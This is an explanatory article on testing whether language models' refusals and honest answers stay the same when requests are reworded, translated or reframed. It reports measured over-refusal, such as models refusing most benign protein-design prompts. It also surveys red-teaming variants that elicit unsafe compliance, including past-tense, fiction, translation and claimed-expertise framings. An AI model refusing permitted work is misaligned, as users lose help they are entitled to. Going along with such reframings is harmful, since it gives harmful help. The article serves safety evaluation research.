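# Invariance of language-model safety behavior under rewording, translation and framing

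## Refusals, honest answers and behavioral tests

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text and produces new text in reply to a prompt, the message a user types. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train the models further to help with ordinary requests, refuse harmful ones and answer questions truthfully, and this pattern is called the model's safety behavior. The behavior is invariant if it stays the same when someone rewords a request, translates it or frames it differently in a way that should not matter. A request's surface form is its particular wording, language, tense or frame.

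Researchers test for invariance by writing variants of an original request, called the seed, and comparing how the model responds to each. These tests are useful in practice because people do not phrase requests the way a test's author would, many do not write in English, and a person with a harmful aim can ask again in other words. The tests can also help diagnose why a model refuses. If it refuses a request in one wording and grants it in another, the difference between the wordings is evidence about what the refusal depended on. The practical reason for testing is much more settled than how much this evidence shows, or whether a model that behaves the same across all variants must be behaving safely for a good reason.

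### How models learn to refuse and to tell the truth

Training starts from written rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which contains hard rules that no user can override and defaults that users can change. Truthfulness is one of the firmer defaults. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction can set it aside. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a similar but longer document, *Claude's Constitution*. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and to avoid creating false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis.

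*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models to follow such rules. Plain refusal training treats every prompt as either safe or unsafe and teaches the model to comply fully or to decline. For its o1 and o3 models, OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment. Trainers attach the relevant safety policy to a prompt, instruct a model to consult it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A judge model filters out the unsafe answers. The trainers then remove the policy and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward the model for refusing in the right cases.

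With GPT-5, the focus of safety training moved from the prompt to the answer. In safe-completion training, graders give each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *r* = *h* × *s*. An unsafe answer with *s* = 0 therefore gets no reward, however useful it is. A refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative can still get a fair amount of reward, because indirect help counts toward the helpfulness score.

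The change was a response to refusal decisions that varied with a request's wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the same technical information about pyrotechnics in two ways. The model refused the version that sounded slightly more suspicious and answered the other in full. They argue that refusal training centers on the intent a prompt implies, which makes the decision brittle when that intent is unclear. One published answer to each version is weak evidence, since a model may decide differently when given the same prompt again, but the explanation is plausible and comes from the company that trained the model.

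A model can make two kinds of error: unsafe compliance, which is giving usable help with a harmful request, and over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless one. Either figure alone would be easy to improve. For example, a model could avoid all unsafe compliance by refusing every request. Developers now tend to report both figures, as Anthropic did in its July 2026 system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI did in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra.

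### What a single wording can hide

A safety benchmark is a fixed list of test prompts, often with one wording for each harmful request. If a model refuses 95 of 100 such prompts, the score shows only that it refused those particular wordings. Showing that it would refuse the same 95 requests in other wordings takes further evidence, though the score is commonly read that way. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity (2026)* defines robustness as requiring safe behavior to remain stable when the surface form of a prompt changes but its harmful intent does not.

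*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,836 altered prompts from 97 seed prompts in an existing benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95% of the seeds. On the altered prompts, automatic graders flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the seed but appeared to comply with a variant. Human reviewers confirmed only 19. In the rest, the alteration had changed the harmful intent, the model had not really complied, or both. The fixed list of seeds therefore missed real failures, but relying on the automatic graders alone would have overstated their number about sixteenfold.

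Testing with a single wording also has a subtler problem. Even a perfect score doesn't show which rule the model has learned, because different rules can give the same answers on the same test items. Researchers in language processing ran into this problem years before anyone tested chat assistants for refusals.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge." By 2019 several systems did well on the standard test for this task, but McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that they were using a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the right response in familiar data but is not what makes the response right. The suspected feature was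 word overlap, meaning that a system would answer that the second sentence follows whenever all of its words appear in the first.

When that rule applied, it usually gave the right label in the training data. In MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that supported the overlap rule and 261 that contradicted it. Of the 261, 133 had a negation in the first sentence and none in the second, so a model could label them correctly using a separate shortcut about the word "not" and still keep the overlap rule. The imbalance probably came from how people wrote the sentences. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics (2020)* suggests that crowd workers, asked for a sentence that follows from a given one, saved effort by reusing its words.

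To distinguish real inference from the overlap rule, McCoy and colleagues needed sentence pairs for which the two give different answers. They generated 30,000 pairs from templates, half of which the overlap rule (or one of two narrower versions of it) gets right and half of which it gets wrong. They tested four models, including BERT, then among the strongest. The models were almost always correct on the pairs the rule gets right, but their accuracy on the others was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored about 84% on the ordinary test and 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

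Crowd workers found the new sentences harder than the standard ones, with 76% correct overall, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so difficulty alone probably does not explain the models' lopsided errors. BERT did not seem to lack the grammar either, since earlier work had shown it to be good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subject from object. More likely, BERT had the relevant information, but its training on inference did little to make it use that information.

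McCoy and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding 30,000 new examples of the same types to the training data, and most of the models then did very well. When they held some types back, the results were less consistent. BERT handled certain unfamiliar cases but scored 0% on passive sentences whose conclusion did follow. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, probably because most of the passive sentences left in its training data had conclusions that did not follow.

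A model that relies on word overlap ignores word order, so its answers stay the same however the words are rearranged. This matters for safety testing because the model in this case would have passed any test that used only rearrangements that preserve the meaning. Testers found the failure because some rearrangements changed the meaning and the model's answer stayed the same when it should have changed.

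### Metamorphic testing

Testing by comparison comes from software engineering. Ordinary software testing needs an oracle, a way to know the correct output for a given input, which many programs lack. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed instead running a program on related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs in both directions, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*. The researchers planted an error in such a program. For one query, it returned a path of length 34, which looks reasonable. Reversing the query exposes the error without anyone needing to know the right answer.

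The method has limits that also apply to language models. If the program gave the same wrong distance in both directions, the comparison would not reveal the error. The relation must also hold for the problem being tested. In a network with one-way links, the two distances can correctly differ, so a tester who expected them to match would report errors in a correct program.

Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, write the general relation for a language model *P*. Let *f* be the change to the input *x*, and let *g* be the change one expects in the output. The model passes if

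*P*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*P*(*x*)).

When *g* leaves the output unchanged, the formula describes an invariance test. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models (2026)* gives a simple example in which replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a program classifies a sentence as positive or negative.

With ordinary language, it is hard to be sure of *f*. Racharak and colleagues, who prepared tests of this kind for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, include a negation test that expects the opposite answer after the change. Their example asks whether it would be common to find a penguin in Miami, then changes "common" to "not uncommon". The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so a model that rightly gave the same answer to both would fail the test. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing (2025)*, which catalogued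 191 such relations and ran 561,297 groups of test inputs on three models, describes false alarms as a major remaining problem.

### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought these ideas into language processing with a method called CheckList. They thought a single accuracy figure overstated how good models were, partly because test data tend to share the training data's biases, and gave little help in finding where a model failed.

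CheckList is a grid in which each row is a capability that a language system should have and each column is one of three types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities to start with, including vocabulary, negation, robustness to typos, the handling of names and places, the order of events, and fairness.

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers that all test one behavior, much as a unit test in software engineering checks one small component on its own. To test negation, for example, a template with slots for the negation, verb and noun can generate many sentences like "I didn't love the food", and a sentiment classifier should label them all negative.

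An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not matter and checks that the behavior stays the same. For example, changing the destination in an airline customer's complaint from San Jose to Denver should not change its sentiment. A directional test makes a change that should matter and checks that the behavior changes as expected. If a tester adds "You are lame." to a message directed at an airline, the sentiment score should not go up. Both tests come from metamorphic testing, and neither requires a label for the original message. They do need a tolerance for small changes in the model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

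They ran the tests on paid sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in late 2019. The failure rates in part of the grid for Google's service show how results can differ between columns.

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Names and places | 0.0% | 20.8% | no test |
| Negation | 76.4% | no test | no test |

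In the row for names and places, Google's service made no errors on the simple cases, but its rating changed in 20.8% of cases when only a location changed. It failed 54.2% of the time on sentences such as "The food is not poor", which should be rated positive or neutral. Two research models in the same study scored above 90% on the negated sentences in a standard test set, but both failed simple negation tests. These systems are long out of date, so the numbers are of historical interest. Later safety researchers looked for the same pattern of a good overall score alongside a glaring local failure.

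Ribeiro and colleagues found that the commercial services passed a simple fairness check, rating sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral. They took this to mean only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests", not that the services were fair.

### A neighbor's email account

The three types of test also apply to refusals. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for help getting into a neighbor's email account without the neighbor knowing. A minimum functionality test checks that the assistant refuses, as it should. In an invariance test, the user might instead ask how to read the email of the person next door without being noticed. Only the wording has changed, so the assistant should still refuse. In a directional test, the user asks for help getting back into their own account after being locked out, and the assistant should help.

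The value of having all three becomes clearer if one imagines several assistants, each of which refuses for a different reason.

| What the refusal depends on | Neighbor's account | Same request, reworded | User's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the assistant refuses everything | refuses (right) | refuses (right) | refuses (wrong) |
| The word "neighbor" | refuses (right) | helps (wrong) | helps (right) |
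| Any talk of getting into an account | refuses (right) | refuses (right) | refuses (wrong) |
| Whether the user has a right to the account | refuses (right) | refuses (right) | helps (right) |

All four assistants respond alike to the plain request. Rewording it exposes only the one that reacts to the word "neighbor". The assistant that refuses everything and the one that reacts to any talk of accounts are both perfectly invariant, much like the inference models that ignored word order, and only a request about the user's own account exposes them. An assistant that helped with both versions of the harmful request would also be invariant, so the comparison must include the plain request.

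Three prompts are still rather weak evidence, because an assistant that relied on a list of suspicious phrases, such as "neighbor" and "next door", would respond correctly to all of them. Correct responses to more rewordings would make this explanation less likely, provided the new versions avoid the phrases on the list.

The tests also require someone to judge which changes should matter. Askell and colleagues give an example that works as a directional test in the opposite direction: Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but should decline if the user adds that the knife is for killing a sister. The added words rightly reverse the answer, even though the object and technique are the same. A changed decision therefore counts as a flip, and as a fault, only between policy-equivalent prompts, meaning prompts that call for the same kind of response under the rules the model is supposed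 to follow.

Honest answers fit the same scheme. An assistant should say yes when asked whether a long random password is harder to guess than the name of a pet. It should still say yes if the user says they are convinced of the opposite; shifting the answer towards what the user appears to believe or want is sycophancy. If the question is instead whether the pet's name is harder to guess, the answer should change to no. An assistant that says yes to everything would pass the first two tests but fail the third.

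### Reasons and explanations

In the table, the reason for a refusal is the feature of the request on which the refusal depends, in the sense that these tests can investigate. If that feature changes and the rest of the request stays the same, the decision changes. A model's explanation is what it writes about its decision, and this can differ from the reason. For example, an assistant that reacts to the word "neighbor" might well write that it cannot help because people have a right to privacy. That explanation would sound reasonable, but it would be false because the assistant was responding to the word.

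Askell and colleagues want Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that actually drives its behavior, but they don't say how far training achieves this aim. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the "right" outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in situations unlike those it trained on.

The pyrotechnics example shows how a gap between a model's explanation for a decision and its actual reason can be detected. Before refusing, o3 wrote that its policy did not allow the instructions requested in the prompt. But it answered another request for the same instructions, so this explanation cannot by itself account for the difference between the two decisions. Finding out what does would require varying the wording one feature at a time and sending each version enough times to compare the changes in decisions with the noise floor, the rate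 at which decisions change when the same prompt is repeated.

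## When two prompts make the same request

Comparing o3's two answers about pyrotechnics is informative only if both requests deserved the same response. Every invariance test similarly assumes that its variants are policy-equivalent. Testers often justify this assumption by arguing that the variants have the same meaning or intent, but two prompts can share either without being policy-equivalent.

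### Meaning, intent and policy

Two prompts have the same literal meaning if they ask for the same thing in different words, as a sentence and a good translation of it do. The right response can also depend on who is asking and in what setting, which literal meaning leaves out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows some rules to vary with the product and with characteristics of the user, such as age, so a fifteen-year-old and an adult could type the same sentence and deserve different answers. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first draft of these rules, notes that the legality of a request can depend on where the user and the developer are.

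The task can also change while the content stays the same. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's February 2025 rules let a model transform restricted content that the user supplies. The model may therefore translate a pasted text containing someone's private details into Spanish, but refuse a request to produce the same details in Spanish itself.

Intent is a user's purpose in asking. Safety researchers often try to hold it fixed, but a model receives only the prompt. Someone who plans to break into a neighbor's email might first ask how email providers verify a customer who has forgotten a password. That person has the same intent as someone who asks outright for help breaking in. A model should still answer the password question, because nearly everyone who asks it has a harmless purpose.

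Policy-equivalence depends on which rules apply, because it compares the responses those rules call for. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 18, 2026 revision of the Model Spec that clarified, among other things, how models should treat teenagers and handle false premises. Two prompts might be equivalent under one version of the Spec but not the next, or under OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's. Careful reviewers may also disagree about a single version, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that it can be ambiguous how the Spec applies.

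Policy-equivalent prompts can have little else in common. A request for help with shoplifting and a request for help getting into a neighbor's email, for example, are policy-equivalent because both call for a refusal. If a model refused one and granted the other, that would be a fault because of this equivalence, but the prompts differ in too many ways for testers to tell what caused it. Testers therefore start from a seed and change as little as they can, which helps them find the cause of a flip.

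### Five variants of the email request

Take as the seed a request for help getting into a neighbor's email account without the neighbor knowing, which a model should refuse.

The case for giving the same response is strongest when one prompt closely paraphrases the other. Asking how to read the email of the person next door without being noticed involves the same victim, harm and help as asking how to secretly read a neighbor's email. But a paraphrase can lose a detail. If the user doesn't mention going unnoticed, the neighbor might be traveling and have asked them to look for a message. A model might then reasonably ask about permission before deciding whether to help.

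Helping someone secretly read a neighbor's email does the same harm whichever language they ask in. OpenAI's rules also support giving the same response. OpenAI says that in its own consumer products, adapting a model to a locality should never override anything above the lowest level of its rules, except to comply with the law. That exception is the main argument for responding differently, since a language is a clue to the user's country and laws differ. But it is a weak clue, and local law is unlikely to make secretly reading a neighbor's email harmless. A bad translation is a bigger practical risk, so someone who knows both languages should check that the translated request still includes the secrecy and the lack of consent.

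A past-tense question, such as how people used to get into other people's email accounts, is harder to classify as the same request or a different one. A method that still works is just as usable when the answer describes it in the past tense. But the question also has an ordinary historical answer about weak passwords and careless users, and it mentions neither a neighbor nor a plan, so the change of tense has removed part of what made the seed harmful. A model could give a general history and leave out any procedure that would work today.

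Something similar applies when the user asks for a scene in a novel where a character secretly opens a neighbor's email. Accurate instructions would be no safer as dialogue, which is the argument for treating the two requests alike. But fiction about snooping is common, and the scene needs a motive and some tension much more than a working method, so the best response is probably to write the scene and leave the method out. Whether this prompt is equivalent to the seed depends on what the grader records. If the grader records refusals, the right results differ, because the model should refuse the seed and write the scene. If the grader records whether the answer gives usable help with breaking into the account, the right result is "no" for both. The choice of what to record matters more for models with safe-completion training, which rewards partial answers.

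Finally, suppose the user claims to work in computer security. The case for the same refusal is strong, because anyone can type such a claim and a security job doesn't give anyone a right to a neighbor's account. OpenAI's rules also tell the model not to let a user's message influence how it interprets higher-ranking rules, but this instruction does not settle how far the model should believe a factual claim. Security professionals do test accounts with the owner's permission, and a model that ignored every stated role would refuse a lot of legitimate work. If the user adds that the neighbor has agreed to the test, the request as described is no longer for unauthorized access. Reasonable policies could differ on how much an unverifiable statement of consent should count. Someone testing invariance should either find out what the policy requires or leave this variant out.

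### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, put the idea behind these tests into mathematical form. Let *M* be a model and *X* its input, and let *Z* be a feature that should not influence the output. Write *X*(*z*) for the input that would have existed if *Z* had taken the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. The model is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

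*M*(*X*(*z*)) = *M*(*X*(*z*′))

for all values *z* and *z*′, apart from cases with zero probability. In plain words, changing *Z* and nothing else never changes the output. If *Z* is the language of a request and *M* returns either "refuse" or "help", the English and Swahili versions of the email request must get the same decision.

The definition assumes that *Z* should not matter. If a tester let *Z* stand for whether the account's owner has consented, a model would have to ignore consent to satisfy the formula, and the mathematics would not reveal the mistake. Veitch and colleagues leave the choice of *Z* to the analyst. In one of their examples, replacing a comedy actor's name with a romantic lead's changes the star rating that a model predicts from a movie review. They say that whether it is reasonable to use a film's genre this way depends on the application.

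The definition also requires everything else to stay the same, which is hard to achieve with ordinary language. Veitch and colleagues did so in an artificial experiment. They tossed a virtual coin for each product review and, depending on the result, replaced common words such as "the" with a nonsense version. For a more natural test, they swapped positive and negative adjectives, but this gave only a limited set of matched pairs. Changes to prompts usually alter more than one thing. A translation can change a request's tone and length as well as its language, and the past-tense question about email no longer mentioned the victim.

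A further difficulty is that chat assistants' decisions are partly random. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) distinguish between invariance of each individual outcome and invariance of the probabilities. In their example, changing a variable *Z* always flips the result of a coin toss, but the chance of heads is one half whatever *Z* is. For a model that samples its answers, the probabilities are easier to test, by sending each version many times and comparing the refusal rates. A model that refuses both versions of the email request half the time would pass this test, even though half of its decisions are wrong.

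### Counting errors without an answer key

As in metamorphic testing, a tester who does not know the right answers can still find errors by comparing the answers given. For refusals, the comparison also gives a minimum error rate. Suppose the model must either refuse or help, and the same decision is right for both prompts in a pair. If the model refuses one prompt and helps with the other, exactly one of its decisions is wrong, even if the tester does not know which.

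Now take *N* such pairs, which produce 2*N* decisions, and let *f* be the share of pairs that flip. The flipped pairs contain *fN* errors, and the other pairs may contain more. The average error, meaning the share of all decisions that are wrong, is therefore at least

*fN* / 2*N* = *f*/2.

With 100 pairs and a flip rate of 20%, the 20 flipped pairs contain 20 errors among 200 decisions, so the average error is at least 10%. In each of the other 80 pairs, the model is either right twice or wrong twice. The average error can therefore range from 10%, if the model is right on all 80, to 90%, if it is wrong on all 80 and makes 160 more errors. A model with a high flip rate must make many mistakes, but one with a low flip rate may make many too.

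The bound also doesn't show whether the errors are on the seeds or the variants. All 20 could be on the variants, so a model could score perfectly on the seeds and still get 20% of the variants wrong. Nor does the bound distinguish unsafe compliance from over-refusal, because that requires judging whether the request in each pair is harmful.

The same reasoning gives a weaker bound for larger groups. If a model gives conflicting decisions on *n* equivalent prompts, at least one decision is wrong, so if this happens in a fraction *f* of groups, the average error is at least *f*/*n*. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested groups of identical prompts, which are certain to be equivalent. It gave 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, under 20 combinations of settings that control the randomness of its answers. The decision changed at least once for 32% of the prompts,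 so the average error was at least 1.6%. The model refused in 83.1% of cases, so if refusal was always right, the actual error was about 17%.

Grading mistakes can also make a decision appear to change when it did not. When a different model graded Llama's answers in the same study, the measured share of prompts with a changed decision was 27.3%.

The argument fails if the pairs are not equivalent. When the right answers to two prompts differ, as they do for the neighbor's account and the user's own, a changed decision can mean that the model got both right, and an unchanged decision means that it got exactly one wrong. Suppose a share *u* of the pairs in a test set are of this kind by mistake, and the decision changed on a share *f* of all pairs. At best, the changes fell on the pairs where they belonged, and the guaranteed error is then half the difference between *f* and *u*. If both are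 20%, the guaranteed error is zero, and the model may have been right every time even though its decision changed on a fifth of the pairs.

If only 10% of the pairs are mismatched, the same 20% rate of changed decisions still guarantees an average error of at least 5%. Testers can therefore strengthen their evidence by checking that each variant preserves the intent of its seed prompt. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* used a judge model for this check. When only the variants that passed were counted, the share of seeds for which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe help with at least one version fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, and for two other models it did not change. Altered intent therefore explains few of these failures, although two prompts with the same intent can still call for different responses.

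### A model that refuses everything

Like the first assistant in the email example, a program that refuses every prompt never changes its decision when a request is reworded. It satisfies the formula for counterfactual invariance whatever *Z* is, and it gets a perfect score on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests. In a directional test, the two prompts in each pair have different right answers, so the program is wrong half the time, as is a model that always helps.

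Image-recognition researchers had already run into this problem. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that neural networks were too sensitive to changes that should not matter and also "too invariant" to changes that should. They could alter what almost any image showed without changing the network's internal activations. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that some defenses encourage the second failure. The defenses made classifiers of handwritten digits stable under small numerical changes to an image, but the classifiers then kept their old answers even when those changes altered what a person sees. In some cases, such changes reduced a classifier's true accuracy to the level of random guessing.

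Demanding too much invariance can leave a constant answer as the only solution. Fawkes and Evans prove that if every feature of the input depends causally on *Z*, then for almost all models of the data with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are constant. In the exceptions, the effects of changing *Z* happen to cancel out. For example, if changing *Z* adds two to a number, a function that depends only on whether the number is odd or even is unaffected. The theorem matters less for tests that change only the wording, since rewording the email request does not change who owns the account. But a developer who wanted decisions to be unaffected by a change that touched everything in the prompt could get only a model that always refused or always helped.

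Veitch and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained a language-inference model with a penalty for basing its predictions on negation words such as "not". A moderate penalty improved the model's accuracy on the hardest groups of examples, but too strong a penalty made it give the same answer to every input.

### Matched biology prompts

On some subjects, a few commercial models refuse nearly every request. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 141 prompts about designing and analyzing proteins, grouped into 47 matched triples. (An unrelated benchmark, also called *RefusalBench* (2025), tests whether models decline questions that the documents supplied to them cannot properly answer.) Each triple applies the same task to three different proteins. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version uses a protein from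 a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. This makes it a directional test, but the control is imperfect because the prompts in the published example also differ slightly in phrasing and in the software they mention.

Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt five times to 19 models in May 2026 and had other models classify the answers. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers used Youden's *J* to measure how well each model told the two kinds of prompt apart. Here, *J* is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. It is 1 for a model that refuses all the dual-use prompts and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both at the same rate.

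| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary model that always refuses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

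If every benign prompt should get help and every dual-use prompt should be refused, the average error on the two groups is (1 − *J*)/2. This is about 48% for Kimi K2.6 and 11% for Grok 4.20, compared with 50% for a model that always refuses. A test using only reworded dual-use prompts would probably show Kimi to be the steadier of the two, because it refuses nearly everything. Such a test would also miss the change between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Both refused every dual-use prompt, but 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign ones.

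Directional tests also need a judgment about policy. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so a policy might well allow help with many of them. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more prompts that openly ask for something harmful and have no defensive or medical purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 96.0% of these. Replacing the dual-use prompts with them raises Gemini's *J* from 0.132 to 0.922, but raises Kimi's only to 0.085 because Kimi still refuses most benign requests. The online leaderboard for Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench* uses this second calculation and places Gemini third. Kimi does badly on either calculation, but whether Gemini does well depends on whether the policy allows help with dual-use research.

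A model's readiness to refuse is also easier to change than its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) measured the two separately in 13 models while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's message. All 13 were more ready to refuse under the family of system prompts labeled "Refuse" than under the one labeled "Answer". Their ability to tell requests apart changed much less, and it varied far more between models than between families of system prompts. A developer could therefore reduce flips on harmful prompts just by making a model more ready to refuse.

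Weidener and colleagues' check on system prompts shows how refusal rates that are already at 100% can distort a comparison. They tried four alternative system prompts on five models, using 36 of the biology prompts. The overall refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three models varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. But the Claude models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four system prompts, so their rates on those prompts could not rise. On the benign prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate varied from 41.7% to 61.7%.

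## Rewording within one language

A flip is easy to count when each seed has one variant. Most researchers write several, and the same answers can then produce quite different overall results depending on how they combine those answers.

### How flips are counted

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 harmful requests, each in its original wording and in two rewordings, and the model gives unsafe help with 10 of the 100 in each form. The equal 10% rates don't show that rewording made no difference, because the model may have failed on different requests each time. The number of requests that got unsafe help in at least one form is 10 if the model failed on the same requests each time, and 30 if it failed on a different 10 each time.

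The union is the share of seeds for which the model gives unsafe help with at least one form. In this example it could be from 10% to 30%. New exposure is the share of seeds for which the model responds safely to the original wording but gives unsafe help with at least one other form, so a test of only the original wording misses them. Here it could be from 0% to 20%. On harmless prompts, testers can similarly count new over-refusals, which are seeds that the model answers in the original wording but refuses in another.

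The union and new exposure can only rise as a tester adds forms, and randomness alone will push them up. If a model has a probability *p* of giving unsafe help each time it receives a certain prompt, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in *n* independent tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model has a 2% chance of answering a prompt unsafely on each try, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is about 10% in five tries, 40% in 25 and 87% in 100, even though the wording never changes. A test that counts a seed prompt as unsafe when any of its five forms gets an unsafe answer therefore needs a noise floor. To measure it, the tester sends each original prompt five times, with the same settings and grader, and counts the seeds that get at least one unsafe answer. Only the excess over that floor is evidence about wording.

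Early work reported only the overall rate of unsafe compliance for each form of a request. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and puts each into 20 other forms, making 8,800 more prompts. Some of these forms are translations, encodings or attempts at persuasion, but others are plain rewordings. Across eight models, turning commands into questions changed the rate of unsafe compliance by between −13 and +2 percentage points, and adding misspellings changed it by between −2 and +12. These are net changes, so they don't show how many requests flipped in each direction. A change of one or two points on 440 requests could also easily be due to chance.

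Xie and colleagues count any answer that doesn't help as a refusal, so some of their scores are misleading. Most of the models could not read the encoded requests and replied with nonsense, which made them appear much safer. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, ran the same 20 styles on 17 model configurations and gave the same warning about encoded prompts. They also reported the style in which each model complied most often. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those in that style. The second figure is the highest of 20 rates, so it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to an ordinary rewording.

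### Sending the same prompt again

A model writes its answer one piece at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable piece, so the same prompt should get the same answer.

Language models often answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, even at settings meant to make their output repeatable. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of answers were identical between runs at such a setting. Computers process prompts in batches, and the make-up of a batch changes the order in which numbers are added. The rounding then differs slightly, one word changes, and the rest of the answer diverges. Most of these differences do not affect whether the model refuses. The same paper found that the refusal verdict changed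 in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and that changes in opposite directions nearly canceled out. A benchmark's overall score can therefore stay almost the same between runs while individual verdicts change.

Erik Larsen found higher rates in *The Instability of Safety*, which used 20 combinations of settings, with five repeats at each of four temperatures. Larsen gave the harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models, and had a judge model label every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 0, the share of prompts whose label changed at least once ranged from 4.9% (Gemma 3 12B) to 12.0% (Qwen3 8B). At temperature 1, it ranged from 12.6% to 23.6%.

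Some of those changes came from the judge. Larsen looked at prompts where a model's five answers at temperature 0 matched character for character, so any change in label could only come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 such prompts for Qwen 2.5 7B, but to only 1 of 643 for Llama. The "partial help" label also adds changes, because hedged answers are hard to classify. Across all temperatures, the label changed for an average of 24.9% of prompts per model. That figure fell to 17.8% when Larsen merged partial help with compliance, and to 11.4% when it was merged with refusal.

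The amount of noise also depends on the subject of the request. On 89.3% of the prompts that asked for copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers received the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm was that unstable. There is probably no standard noise floor that applies across studies, since the floor also depends on the model, the temperature, the grader and the labels.

Testers need more repeated runs at higher temperatures. For Llama, a single answer at temperature 0 matched the most common label of five runs 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, it matched 90.3% of the time, and taking the majority of three answers raised this only to 94.8%.

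### Five forms of 370 harmful requests

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues compared a union of this kind with a measured floor. They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing, and made four variants of each. For the paraphrase, they used software to translate the request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back into English. For the indirect framing, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the request as an indirect or hypothetical question. The other two variants were a Chinese translation and a mixed version with English sentence structure and Chinese noun phrases.

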